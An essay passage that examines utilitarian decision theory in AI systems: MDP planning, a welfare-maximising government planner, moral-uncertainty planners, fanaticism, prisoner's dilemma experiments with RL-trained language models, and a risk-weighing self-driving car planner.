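Working backwards saves a lot of computation in longer problems. An agent that chooses among 10 acts at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences of acts. If there are 1,000 states, the Bellman equation requires only 1,000 × 10 × 20 = 200,000 scores. The method works because, for an agent that maximises expected utility, the rest of the best plan is still best when the agent reaches it. This isn't true for Buchak's cautious chooser, who wanted to gamble halfway through a plan she had made to avoid gambling.

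If a problem has no fixed end, planners usually multiply a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly less than 1. This keeps the total finite. But if γ is 0.95 and each step is a year, a benefit in 50 years counts for about 8 per cent of the same benefit today. A utilitarian who counts everyone equally would need a reason to give people less weight because they live later.

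### Is a reward maximiser already a utilitarian?

In reinforcement learning, an agent uses trial and error to learn a policy meant to maximise its expected total reward. This is not necessarily hedonistic act utilitarianism, although "reward" suggests pleasure. Some designers did combine the two. According to *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025), the plan for the Utilibot used a Markov decision process to maximise expected utility.

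The word "act" fits fairly well because the best policy picks whichever act has the highest expected total utility in the agent's present state, even though a policy may look like a rule.

A reward, like any other score, need not measure anyone's pleasure. Suppose a hospital gives a prescribing program a reward of −1 whenever a patient complains. John will complain if he takes drug A, because he will still have a mild rash. Drugs B and C each have an even chance of curing or killing him, and he won't complain in either case. The program correctly calculates an expected reward of −1 for A and 0 for each of the others, so it prescribes B or C.

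Even if we thought of reward as the machine's own pleasure, a machine that maximised it would be an egoist, not a utilitarian, because it would ignore everyone else's good.

An agent in Jill's position would also not be allowed to learn which drug is lethal by trial and error, because that would mean trying both on patients. So it has to plan with a model of what its actions would do.

### A planner that maximises social welfare

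Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, imagine an AI planner that sets tax rates and public spending. Each state describes the whole society, and the planner's reward for reaching a state is a measure of social welfare calculated from the citizens' utilities. A utilitarian would use the average utility, though the paper also covers measures that give more weight to people who are worse off.

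Berdoz and Wattenhofer call an agent aligned if it always acts to maximise expected total social welfare, with later welfare discounted. They prove that this total equals the value of a state in an ordinary Markov decision process whose reward is social welfare, so standard planning methods apply.

A real agent would not know the true probabilities or everybody's utilities. It would have a world model, which predicts the effects of each act, and could ask a sample of citizens how they would rate the results. Berdoz and Wattenhofer therefore set a weaker standard. A policy is "probably approximately aligned" if, from any given state, its expected welfare is within ε of the best possible, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. They prove that the agent can compute such a policy if

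D < ε² (1 − γ)⁴ / (8 × ΔW²).

D measures the world model's error. It is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities for any state and act. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. ΔW is the difference between the highest and lowest possible totals of discounted welfare.

The proof makes several assumptions:

- The agent has a finite list of acts.
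- Each person's utility stays between fixed limits.
- People's utilities are comparable in whatever way the welfare measure requires.
- The citizens who answer questions can judge a complete state of society.
- The population and its preferences never change.

The last assumption is false over the decades that a tax policy can affect, since people are born, die and change their minds.

The theorem also requires an extremely accurate model. Suppose average utility runs from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.9, so ΔW is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. To guarantee a result within 1 of the best, D must be below 0.1⁴ / (8 × 100), or one eight-millionth. If a tax cut has a 50 per cent chance of causing a recession, a model that puts the chance at 50.03 per cent is too inaccurate. An agent with a less accurate model than the theorem requires might still govern well, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

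To choose an act, the agent samples possible next states from its model, asks citizens to rate them, and repeats the process from the sampled states to a fixed depth. We can put the same figures into the paper's formulas, with two available acts, a δ of 5 per cent and a perfect world model. The agent then has to look 64 steps ahead. It needs about 740 million sampled states to estimate the immediate effect of one act, and 81 times as many to look beyond it. In a country of 10 million people, about 9.9 million would have to rate each sampled state. No computer could run this policy at this setting, although the paper calls it "computable" because the amount of sampling doesn't grow with the number of possible states.

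Berdoz and Wattenhofer accept that their policy requires too much computation and that anyone is unlikely to have a good enough model of society. They think it more realistic to use the same calculation to filter the actions of another agent, such as one built on a language model. The filter blocks any action that doesn't meet a safety threshold. This is meant to keep society out of states from which even the best later policy could not reach an acceptable level of welfare. The safety margin grows with the error in the model of society, so if that model is poor, the filter blocks almost everything and the agent may stop acting. This can do harm, because a government that stops setting taxes still affects people's lives.

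### Planning with more than one moral theory

Berdoz and Wattenhofer's agent may be unsure what will happen, but its designers have decided what matters. People can also be unsure which moral theory is correct, which philosophers call moral uncertainty. Suppose Jill thinks there is a 49 per cent chance that the animals used to produce a drug matter morally. The drug would do John 1 unit of good and, if the animals matter, would do them 1,000 units of harm. If she follows only the theory she finds most likely, she will use the drug and ignore the animals, which seems reckless.

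Many philosophers would extend expected utility to moral theories. Jill would multiply the value each theory assigns to using the drug by her confidence in that theory, add the results and get 1 − 0.49 × 1,000 = −489, so she would not use it. But the calculation works only if both theories measure good in the same unit. In this example they might, because they agree about how much John's relief matters. Utilitarianism and a theory that forbids all killing don't share a unit in this way.

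Comparing utilities across theories is difficult in much the same way as comparing them across people, and philosophers have tried some of the same solutions. One is to give every theory the same range between its best and worst options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the exchange rate between two theories then changes from one choice to the next. An agent could make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another series it could have chosen. Another solution is to give every theory the same variance, but somebody must still decide how to weight the options, as when comparing people.

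Kolker and colleagues built a planner that doesn't need a common unit for comparing moral theories. The people who must approve the system can rank the theories, and a higher-ranked theory always overrides a lower one. If theories have equal rank, the planner uses a procedure based on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's "hypothetical retrospection", which judges a decision by imagining how it would look after each possible outcome.

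Suppose Jill has no test and prescribes drug A. Someone might later object that the cure would have been better, but the objection fails because she had no reason to expect B or C to do better than A. If she prescribes B and John dies, the same person can object that A would have been better and that she should have expected this. The planner counts an objection as successful only if, according to some theory, the alternative both turned out better and had better prospects beforehand. For each policy, the planner multiplies the probability of each outcome by the number of successful objections to it and adds up the results. It chooses the policy with the lowest total, which the paper calls the policy's non-acceptability.

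If utilitarianism is the only theory, this procedure chooses the same policy as maximizing expected utility. Nobody can object to the policy with the highest expected utility, because no alternative had better prospects. Any policy with lower expected utility has at least one outcome that someone can object to.

Kolker and colleagues tested the planner on a standard dilemma. Hal is diabetic and has lost his insulin. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have her permission to take it. In a simple version, a delivery will arrive in two hours, and Hal has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each hour that he waits. If he takes Carla's insulin, there is a 60 per cent chance that both live, a 15 per cent chance that only Hal dies, a 15 per cent chance that only Carla dies and a 10 per cent chance that both die. If each death counts as −10, stealing has an expected utility of

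0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5.

Waiting the full two hours gives Hal only a 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent chance of survival, so waiting has an expected utility of −8.4. A utilitarian would steal the insulin, but under a theory that forbids any chance of breaking the law, Hal would have to wait.

The main experiment used a longer version, with 20 steps of ten minutes and the option of leaving Carla some money. The researchers split the utilitarian theory in two, so that one part counted only Hal's good and the other only Carla's:

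| Theories and their ranks | What Hal does | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's good and Carla's good, equal | Steals | 0.109 |
| Hal's good first, Carla's second | Steals | 0 |
| Carla's good first, Hal's second | Waits | 0 |
| Hal's good, Carla's good and a ban on stealing, all equal | Steals | 0.237 |
| Hal's good and a ban on stealing without compensation, equal; Carla's good second | Steals and leaves the larger sum | 0.147 |

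Kolker and colleagues say the score improves when Hal can justify the theft by paying. But the last run also ranked Carla's good lower, so the payment may not explain all of the improvement.

In the third row, the ranking requires Hal to wait because stealing carries some risk to Carla, although he will almost certainly die if he waits. He would have to wait even if that risk were one in a billion. When theories have equal rank, the planner's fault is that it counts objections without considering how serious they are. A theory on which theft is a minor wrong has as much influence as one on which it is a grave wrong. Splitting utilitarianism into two theories also makes its objections count twice.

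The planner took less than a tenth of a second to solve these problems. But the number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the length of the plan, and Kolker and colleagues recommend the method only for small problems.

### Tiny chances of enormous outcomes

Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this happens on toss n, the world gains 2ⁿ units of good. The expected gain is

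½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which has no limit. An agent that maximises expected good should therefore give up any finite benefit, including a cure for every patient in the hospital, to play once. Half the time it would gain only 2 units.

This is a version of the St Petersburg game, which was originally played for money. Bernoulli's logarithmic curve solves the original problem because each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. It doesn't help when the prizes are already measured in utility.

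Pascal's mugging is a similar puzzle. A stranger tells a hospital robot that he has magic powers and will kill a quadrillion people in another universe unless it hands over its medicines. The robot puts the chance that he is telling the truth at one in a trillion. The expected loss from refusing is then 1,000 lives, so the robot hands over the medicines. If it had been more sceptical, the stranger could have named a larger number. Treating larger threats as less believable would help only if their probability fell at least as fast as the number of victims rose.

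Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it lets tiny chances of enormous outcomes dominate decisions. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, defines fanaticism as the view that an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently good outcome beats any guaranteed good outcome. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, points out that an agent that handles moral uncertainty by averaging over moral theories faces the same problem. A theory the agent thinks almost certainly false can determine what it does if the stakes are high enough according to that theory.

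An obvious solution is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be. If the limit is 1 million units of utility in either direction, a one in a trillion chance can never count for more than a millionth of a unit. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's proof has such a limit, because each person's utility is bounded and the agent maximises the average for a fixed population. But limiting each person's utility doesn't limit the total if the number of people can grow, as it does in the mugger's threat.

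The designers could limit the total instead. As the total approached the limit, saving another million people would add almost nothing to it, because so many others were already doing well. A limited total also conflicts with Harsanyi's third premise, because the planner would no longer be indifferent between a coin toss that cures either both Una and Vic or neither, and a toss that cures exactly one of them.

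The robot could also ignore any chance below some threshold, such as one in a million, but small risks add up. If each dose of a drug has a one in two million chance of killing the patient, the robot would ignore the risk every time, and about five people would die over 10 million doses.

Some philosophers accept fanaticism because they find the alternatives worse. Suppose an agent can save 1,000 people for certain or take a 99 per cent chance of saving a million. The gamble seems better, and a slightly smaller chance of saving a billion seems better still. If each step multiplies the chance by 0.99 and the number of people by 1,000, the chance falls below one in a trillion after about 2,750 steps. If every step is an improvement and preferences are transitive, the final gamble is better than saving 1,000 people for certain. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must reject a step or transitivity.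 An upper limit on utility implies that some step is a mistake, because saving 1,000 times as many people eventually adds too little to make up for the smaller chance.

This argument makes fanaticism harder to dismiss, but it is a poor reason to build a fanatical machine. A machine's estimate of a one in a trillion chance is likely to be very unreliable, and anyone who knew how it made decisions could exploit the machine. Limiting utility is a sensible precaution for designers even if they aren't sure that the limit is correct as a matter of moral theory.

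### The cost of calculation

Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, argues that an act's expected utility is harder to work out than its actual utility. An agent would need to know only the one outcome the act will have to find its actual utility, but needs every outcome it might have, with the value and probability of each, to find its expected utility. Feldman is responding to some utilitarians who use expected utility to answer the long-standing objection that nobody can work out all the consequences of an act.

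Jackson's case looks easy only because he gives Jill three drugs with one or two outcomes each. Feldman found a website listing at least 24,000 prescription drugs available in the United States, and Jill could also combine them or vary the dose. Any prescription could have thousands of possible outcomes. In one of Feldman's examples, John feels so much better after taking a tablet that he and his wife conceive a child, who grows up to be as bad as Hitler. Jill has no idea how likely that outcome is or what utility to assign it.

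A computer removes only part of this difficulty. It could easily list the 288 million pairs of drugs that Jill might prescribe, but it would still need a probability and a value for each outcome, and nobody has these for the distant future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of picking up a pen with one hand or the other, which might change where typhoons strike over the next thousand years. We may be able to ignore the typhoons, because we have no more reason to expect them from one hand than from the other. The choice is harder when we have evidence on both sides and can't tell how to weigh it. If the stakes are large enough, even a small error in a probability can change which option has the highest expected utility.

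Utilitarians can reply that expected utility is only the criterion for a good choice, and that people may decide by simpler methods. Feldman's objection still applies if an agent has to calculate expected utilities to find out which simple method is best.

Researchers on bounded rationality study how to choose well with limited time and information. One approach is to treat further calculation as an act, like Jill's test, whose benefit must outweigh its harm. If a rule of thumb would have her prescribe A and a full calculation would lead her to the test, the calculation adds 15 units of good. It is worth doing only if it harms John by less than that, for example through extra hours of itching. But Jill can't know what a calculation will add until she has done it, and estimating the gain also takes time, so at some point she has to stop and follow a rule she has not checked.

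The designers of a machine are in a better position, because they can choose one method for thousands of similar decisions. They can test several rules of thumb on past cases, compare the average results and install the best one. This testing works well for rashes, since doctors learn within weeks whether a drug has helped. It works much less well for effects that take a century to appear, because no one has records yet of how today's methods turned out.

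## The prisoner's dilemma: rational agents and the greatest total

Jill had to predict the effects of three drugs, but the result of an act often depends on what somebody else decides to do. Game theory is the mathematical study of these situations. Burton and colleagues call utilitarianism "the foundation for the game-theoretic notion of rationality", by which they mean choosing the acts that maximise expected utility.

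Game theory and utilitarianism both judge acts by their outcomes, and both can use expected utility to handle chance. But a player in a game maximises their own utility, while a utilitarian maximises the sum of everybody's. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game in game theory, these two aims lead to opposite choices.

### Two people fishing one lake

Erik and Freya fish the same lake, and each can keep to a quota or overfish. Each cell in the table lists Erik's utility first and Freya's second. Utility here means strength of preference.

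| | Freya keeps to the quota | Freya overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| Erik keeps to the quota | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Erik overfishes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Freya keeps to the quota, Erik gets 5 by overfishing and 3 by keeping to it. If she overfishes, he gets 1 by overfishing and 0 by keeping to the quota. Overfishing is better for him whatever she does, so it is his dominant choice. The same is true for Freya, so they both overfish and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had kept to the quota.

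This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Game theorists call keeping to the quota "cooperating" and overfishing "defecting". Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

Now suppose Erik and Freya are utilitarians, and a point is worth the same to both of them. The total is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. By cooperating, Erik raises the total from 5 to 6 if Freya cooperates and from 2 to 5 if she defects. The same is true for Freya, so cooperating is now dominant for both of them and they reach the greatest total.

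A game theorist can also describe this case by replacing each player's number with the total. As Burton and colleagues point out, utility can represent much more than a player's own reward. So game theory doesn't assume that people are selfish or that they are utilitarians, and it applies equally well to someone who only wants to ruin his neighbour. A group of utilitarians is the special case in which every player maximises the same sum.

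### Multiplying one player's utilities by ten

Freya's choices between lotteries would stay the same if we multiplied all her utilities by ten:

| | Freya cooperates | Freya defects |
|---|---|---|
| Erik cooperates | 3, 30 (total 33) | 0, 50 (total 50) |
| Erik defects | 5, 0 (total 5) | 1, 10 (total 11) |

Freya now compares 50 with 30 and 10 with 0, so she still defects. Nothing has changed for Erik, so the equilibrium is the same. But the greatest total is now 50, which they reach when Erik cooperates and Freya defects. Two utilitarians who accepted these numbers would choose that outcome, and Erik would get nothing.

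So a game theorist can find the equilibrium without knowing whether Freya's points are worth as much as Erik's, but a utilitarian must know this to find the greatest total. If game theory rested on utilitarianism, it would need the same comparison. Game theory's rule for choosing under uncertainty comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which concern one chooser at a time. Burton and colleagues are therefore right that game theory and utilitarianism share a method, but wrong that game theory rests on utilitarianism.

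### Bargaining without comparing people

Suppose Erik and Freya can sign a binding agreement, and they choose it by Nash's rule, which maximizes the product of people's gains over a benchmark. In bargaining, the benchmark is what each player would get without an agreement. If both would otherwise defect, each would get 1, so mutual cooperation gives a product of (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4. No other agreement gives a larger product, even if they can toss a coin to decide who overfishes.

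Unlike the greatest total, this solution stays the same when we multiply Freya's utilities by ten. In 1950 Nash proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions:

- It never passes up an agreement that would be better for both players.
- It treats players alike if their positions are alike.
- It ignores any rescaling of one player's utilities.
- It gives the same answer if the players drop an option that they weren't going to choose.

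But the rule gives more to whoever would do better without a deal. Suppose Erik and Freya are dividing €100, and each person's utility equals the number of euros they receive. If neither would get anything without a deal, the rule splits the money equally. If Erik would get €40 without a deal and Freya would still get nothing, the rule gives Erik €70, the share x that maximises (x − 40) × (100 − x). A utilitarian would see no reason to give Erik more money just because he needs the deal less.

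### Can utilitarians face a prisoner's dilemma?

Some critics have argued that utilitarians face a prisoner's dilemma. If everyone on a campus can save a minute by walking across the lawn, and one more person crossing does no visible harm, then every utilitarian will cross and the lawn will die.

In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, the philosopher Donald Regan (1980) replies that this argument contradicts itself. If no crossing ever made any difference to the grass, all the crossings together would make none either. So at some point another crossing must be expected to do more harm than good, and a utilitarian should then walk round.

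Regan also gives a general proof that if all members of a group want to maximise the same total and each has a dominant choice, those choices together produce the greatest possible total. If we start from any other combination of choices and switch people to their dominant choices one at a time, no switch can lower the total, because a dominant choice is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the others do.

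The proof requires everyone to be maximizing the same total, but two sincere utilitarians may disagree about how to compare people. Suppose that, in the original table, Erik believes each of his points is worth ten of Freya's, while she believes the reverse. By Erik's count, mutual cooperation is worth 33, defecting alone 50, mutual defection 11 and cooperating alone 5, so he should defect whatever Freya does. By her own count, so should she. They end up with 11 by each person's count when they could have had 33, so the dilemma returns even though neither of them is selfish.

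### Two utilitarians and the wrong fish

Even complete agreement about what is good doesn't guarantee the best result. Suppose Erik and Freya are restocking the lake. If they both buy trout, each gets 2. If they both buy perch, each gets 1. If they buy different fish, the fish kill each other and each gets 0. The totals are 4, 2 and 0.

If Freya buys perch, Erik does the most good by buying perch too, since buying trout would reduce the total from 2 to 0. The same is true for Freya if Erik buys perch. So if both buy perch, each has done what act utilitarianism requires, even though the total is half of what it could have been.

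Erik may have to decide before he knows what Freya will do. If he thinks she will buy trout with probability p, the expected total is 4p if he buys trout and 2 × (1 − p) if he buys perch. He should buy trout only if p is more than one third. If their parents always bought perch, each may reasonably expect the other to buy perch, so both will buy it and both expectations will be correct.

Regan's example has the same structure. Two agents, Whiff and Poof, each have a button. The world gains 10 units of good if both push, 6 if neither does, and nothing if only one does. Regan concludes that when everyone obeys act utilitarianism, the best result is always possible but not guaranteed.

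The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that rational, well-informed people of goodwill would choose the best combination. Erik and Freya would probably do that if they had just arrived at the lake. But Regan points out that Mackie's argument never uses the utilitarian principle. If Poof doesn't push, whatever the reason, the principle still requires Whiff not to push. If it is obvious that both should push, that is because of common sense rather than the principle.

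Another reply is that Whiff and Poof are in identical positions, so whatever is right for one is right for the other, and pushing together beats not pushing together. Regan answers with different numbers, which we can illustrate with two lifeguards who see a swimmer in trouble. The result is worth 3 if both swim out, 4 if one swims out while the other watches the beach, and 0 if neither goes. Treating the lifeguards alike would send both into the water, although sending only one would produce the best result.

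Some utilitarians, including Peter Singer, have suggested giving each person an equal share of the credit for what a group achieves. Suppose a village needs 60 people to build a flood wall worth 110 units, and each of its 100 residents could do 1 unit of good at home instead. If 99 people are already building, the last resident would get credit for 110/100 = 1.1 units for joining. On this view he should join, although the wall would be built without him and the 1 unit he could have done at home is lost. Now suppose the wall is worth 50 units and 59 people are building. A 60th builder's share would be 50/60, or about 0.83 units, so on this view he should stay at home, and the wall isn't built. Regan uses both cases to reject shared credit.

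### Co-operative utilitarianism

A rule that everyone should buy trout would give Erik and Freya the best result if they both followed it. But if Freya bought perch anyway, Erik would waste his money and kill the fish by following the rule.

Regan proves that this problem affects every theory that only specifies which act to do. Suppose such a theory always leads each person to do the most good they can, given what others do. If Freya buys perch, the theory must require Erik to buy perch too, and vice versa. When both buy perch, both have obeyed the theory, but together they could have done more good. So no theory of this kind can guarantee both that each person who obeys it does the most good they can, given what others do, and that any group of people who obey it do the most good they can together.

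Regan's alternative, co-operative utilitarianism, also specifies how people should reach their decisions. Erik should

1. be ready to do his part in the best joint plan
2. find out who else is willing and able to do the same
3. find out what everybody else will do
4. work out the best plan for the willing group, given what the others will do
5. do his part in that plan.

If Freya is willing too, they both buy trout. If she will buy perch whatever happens, only Erik is in the willing group, and he buys perch.

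This looks circular, because Erik has to check that Freya has correctly identified him as willing, which depends on whether he has identified her. Regan answers with a detailed procedure that each person can finish in a limited number of steps. The procedure still requires people to know a lot about each other, and it takes time. If the fish shop closes in a minute, they may do better by guessing. Regan leaves such side effects out of the definition of success, and admits that this slightly weakens the case for the theory.

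*Doing Our “Best”?* (Hayward, 2023) also concludes that act utilitarianism is incomplete. A group of altruists who each ask "What should I do, given what the others will do?" can do worse than a group who ask "What should we do?" Hayward thinks both questions give people fundamental moral reasons, so the second is more than a rule of thumb for answering the first. This view fits the lake example well. But the two questions can have different answers, as when Freya has already paid for perch, and Erik then needs a way to choose between those answers.

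### Training agents on the total

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested what learning agents do when their reward is the total payoff. They had pairs of agents with different moral rewards play the prisoner's dilemma and two similar games repeatedly. Some rewards depended on consequences and others on following norms.

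In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), the same researchers, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, later applied this approach to a language model, Gemma 2, a small open model with about two billion parameters. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0. In the prompt, the researchers gave the model the points and both players' last moves, and asked which action would achieve the highest score. They called the choices "action1" and "action2" and never named the game, so that the model couldn't just repeat what it had read about the prisoner's dilemma.

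The main opponent was tit-for-tat, a simple program that copies the other player's last move. The researchers trained the model with four rewards, repeating each experiment five times:

| Reward in each round | What the model learned against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|
| Its own points | To defect |
| Both players' points added together | To cooperate |
| −3 for defecting after the opponent cooperated, otherwise 0 | To keep this norm almost always, and mostly to cooperate |
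| Its own points, with the same penalty | To keep the norm, but to defect about half the time overall |

When two copies of the model learned by playing each other, the utilitarian ones defected slightly more often. The team also trained some models with a selfish reward for 500 episodes, then with the utilitarian reward for another 500. By the end of training, these models cooperated less than those trained with the utilitarian reward throughout, but the two groups behaved similarly in later tests.

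The selfish model's result is a little odd. If tit-for-tat starts by cooperating, five rounds of cooperation earn 15 points, while five rounds of defection earn only 8 (4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1). A selfish player who looked ahead would cooperate until near the end. The model seems to have learned to maximise only the points from the current round.

The utilitarian model had an easier task because, in this game, cooperating raises the total by 2 whatever the opponent does. The model could therefore earn the highest possible reward by always cooperating, without working out a total.

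### Did the model learn to maximise the total?

Tennant and colleagues tested the trained models on four new games against an opponent that moved at random. They measured how far the players' total payoff fell short of the highest possible in each game. The utilitarian model did better in Chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma, but worse in the other three games, where the players need to coordinate. It did worst in Defective Coordination, where both players do best by choosing the action that corresponds to defecting.

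The researchers found that this model cooperated nearly every time, in every game. We can work out from their payoffs what a player who always cooperates, or always defects, would achieve on average against a random opponent:

| Game | Highest total | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
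| Defective Coordination | 8 | 1 | 4 |

In the first four games, a habit of cooperating does at least as well as any other strategy against this opponent. Only Defective Coordination can distinguish that habit from an aim of maximising the total, and the model failed in that game. Its shortfall in Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky was mostly due to the opponent's random moves.

Further checks suggest that the models' choices depended heavily on labels and positions. In the main transfer tests, which used the new labels "action3" and "action4", the models kept the behaviour they had learned in training. But when a test kept the training labels and swapped their meanings, the selfish model appeared very moral, because it kept choosing the label that had meant "defect". Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table also made the selfish models look more cooperative than the morally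 trained ones. When the prompt described a situation without giving payoffs, the models' choices were closer to random.

The experiment shows that a reward equal to the total can make a small model cooperate in the game it trains on, but not that the model acquired a utilitarian aim. Training on several games at once, including some where cooperation lowers the total, would test for that aim better.

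Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that a utilitarian reward also has a practical weakness, because the agent's trainers must know or reliably estimate both players' payoffs, while the norm requires only a memory of the opponent's last move. The payoffs must also be on the same scale. If the opponent's owner reported all its points multiplied by ten, the reward would train the agent to cooperate with an opponent that always defected. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) looks for ways for agents to cooperate without observing each other's rewards.

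### Later experiments and larger groups

Utilitarian training seems to transfer better when no other player is involved. *MoralReason* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to give utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. On dilemmas unlike those in its training, the model's score for agreeing with utilitarianism rose from about 0.21 to 0.96. But the model only judged described situations and never had to predict what another agent would do. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) returns to the repeated prisoner's dilemma and adds a reward for the quality of the model's moral reasoning, which another language model judges.

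Other researchers train agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they do. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on the choices of either a self-interested player or a moral player who considers this. *Kant-Q* (2026) presents a learning algorithm based on a similar idea, for games in which all players are in the same position. An agent that reasons this way would buy trout, because it compares only "everyone buys trout" with "everyone buys perch". It would do less well as a lifeguard, because two lifeguards who must follow the same rule get only 3 if both swim out. The best they can do without telling each other apart is an average of 3.2, if each swims out with a probability of 80 per cent.

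Agents that cooperate unconditionally are also easy to exploit. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier studies in which moral constraints made language models more cooperative but more vulnerable to selfish opponents. In the original fishing game, a utilitarian Erik keeps to the quota even if Freya always overfishes, because the total is then 5 instead of 2. That is the right choice by utilitarian standards if they play only once, but if they fish together for years, he might do more good by overfishing until she agrees to stop, since the total would then rise to 6.

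The problem may be worse in large groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis and Leibo (2026) asked three leading language models to write strategies for games about shared resources and turn them into computer code. Some strategies were selfish and others aimed at the collective good. The researchers then simulated populations in which agents tended to copy the strategies that earned the most. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and welfare fell to a low level.

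In the fishing game, when a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns 0 and the defector earns 5. Anyone who copies the higher earner will therefore defect, even though the total falls to 2 once both players defect. So if a company's customers choose agents by how much they earn for their owners, the company can't assume that agents with a utilitarian reward will stay common.

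## A self-driving car that weighs risks to everyone on the road

Car buyers also have a reason to choose a car that puts its owner first. Suppose a self-driving car is carrying Lena along a road, with a truck on its left and a cyclist, Karim, on its right. Moving right increases the risk to Karim, who has no protection in a collision, while moving left increases the risk to Lena, because the truck is much heavier than the car. Nobody is about to crash, but the car's position in the lane affects how the risk is divided between them.

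*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a program that chooses a car's path by explicitly weighing the risks to everyone nearby. One part of the calculation is utilitarian because it minimises the average risk to these people. Other parts consider equality, the worst possible injury and who is responsible for the danger. Each person's score measures physical harm, so lower is better.

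### From possible paths to risks

The program repeats four steps as the car drives:

1. It generates many trajectories, which are paths with speeds, and calculates the risk that each one puts on each road user.
2. It sorts the trajectories by whether they are feasible and safe enough.
3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the best available group.
4. The car starts along the trajectory with the lowest cost, and the program plans again at the next time step.

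Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), develops the planner further and uses trajectories two seconds long. Longer ones took more computing time without working much better. Unlike a planner that solves the Bellman equation, this one assigns no value to what happens after those two seconds.

The program estimates the chance of a collision by using a neural network to predict where every other road user will be. Each prediction consists of a most likely position and a bell-shaped spread of probability around it. The program then calculates how much of that spread falls within the space the car will occupy. This accounts for uncertainty about what other people will do, but not for the possibility that the car's sensors have missed someone.

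The program then estimates how badly a collision would hurt each person, on a scale from 0 to 1. It starts with the sudden change in that person's velocity. For road user A in a collision with B, this is

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α),

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian who is standing still at 50 kilometres an hour, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 kilometres an hour and the car's by about 2. The harm score is

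H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × Δv − c_area)),

an S-shaped curve that rises with Δv. The researchers fitted the constants to American crash records, using separate curves for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The constant c_area depends on which part of a vehicle is hit.

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) reuses this formula in a later planner and lists the constants. With those constants, a crash into the side of a vehicle scores 0.08 if it changes the vehicle's speed by 10 metres a second, and 0.34 if the change is 20.

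Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm:

R = p × H.

If one trajectory has a 20 per cent chance of hitting Karim with a harm of 0.45, his risk is 0.09. The program calculates this risk for every moment of the trajectory and keeps the highest value. Driving close beside Karim for two seconds therefore scores the same as passing equally close for an instant, although the longer exposure is probably more dangerous.

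### One harm scale for every body

The curve measures harm only indirectly, as the probability that a crash causes an injury of at least level 3 on a standard medical scale from 1 to 6. Taken literally, R is therefore the chance that someone will be seriously injured in a collision. A death and a badly broken leg count the same, and a sprained wrist doesn't count at all. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoid deciding whether death is worse than a disabling injury, but counting the two equally amounts to treating them as equally bad.

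The planner can add Lena's risk to Karim's because a serious injury has the same weight whoever suffers it. This is a convention, like the hospital's decision to set full health at 1 for every patient. It has a firmer basis than Jeremy's labels, since doctors can check an injury without asking how unpleasant it feels. But a broken hand may harm a pianist much more than a singer, and the scale can't reflect the difference.

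The researchers also exclude age, gender and quality of life, in line with the recommendations of ethics committees. Excluding age stops the car from giving an old man less protection because he has fewer years to live, but it also stops the car from giving him more protection because the same impact would injure him more severely. A utilitarian who wanted to count everyone's injuries equally would still have a reason to include his greater risk of severe injury.

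The researchers also departed from the crash data for the sake of fairness. In the crash records, an impact on the driver's side looked worse than one on the other side because the driver's seat is always occupied. They treated the two sides as equal so that the car would not disadvantage front-seat passengers. A strict utilitarian might have kept the difference, since hitting an empty seat does less harm.

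A larger departure from utilitarianism is that the program gives each road user one risk and has no data on how many people are in a vehicle. A minibus with ten passengers therefore counts as much as one cyclist.

### A limit on acceptable risk

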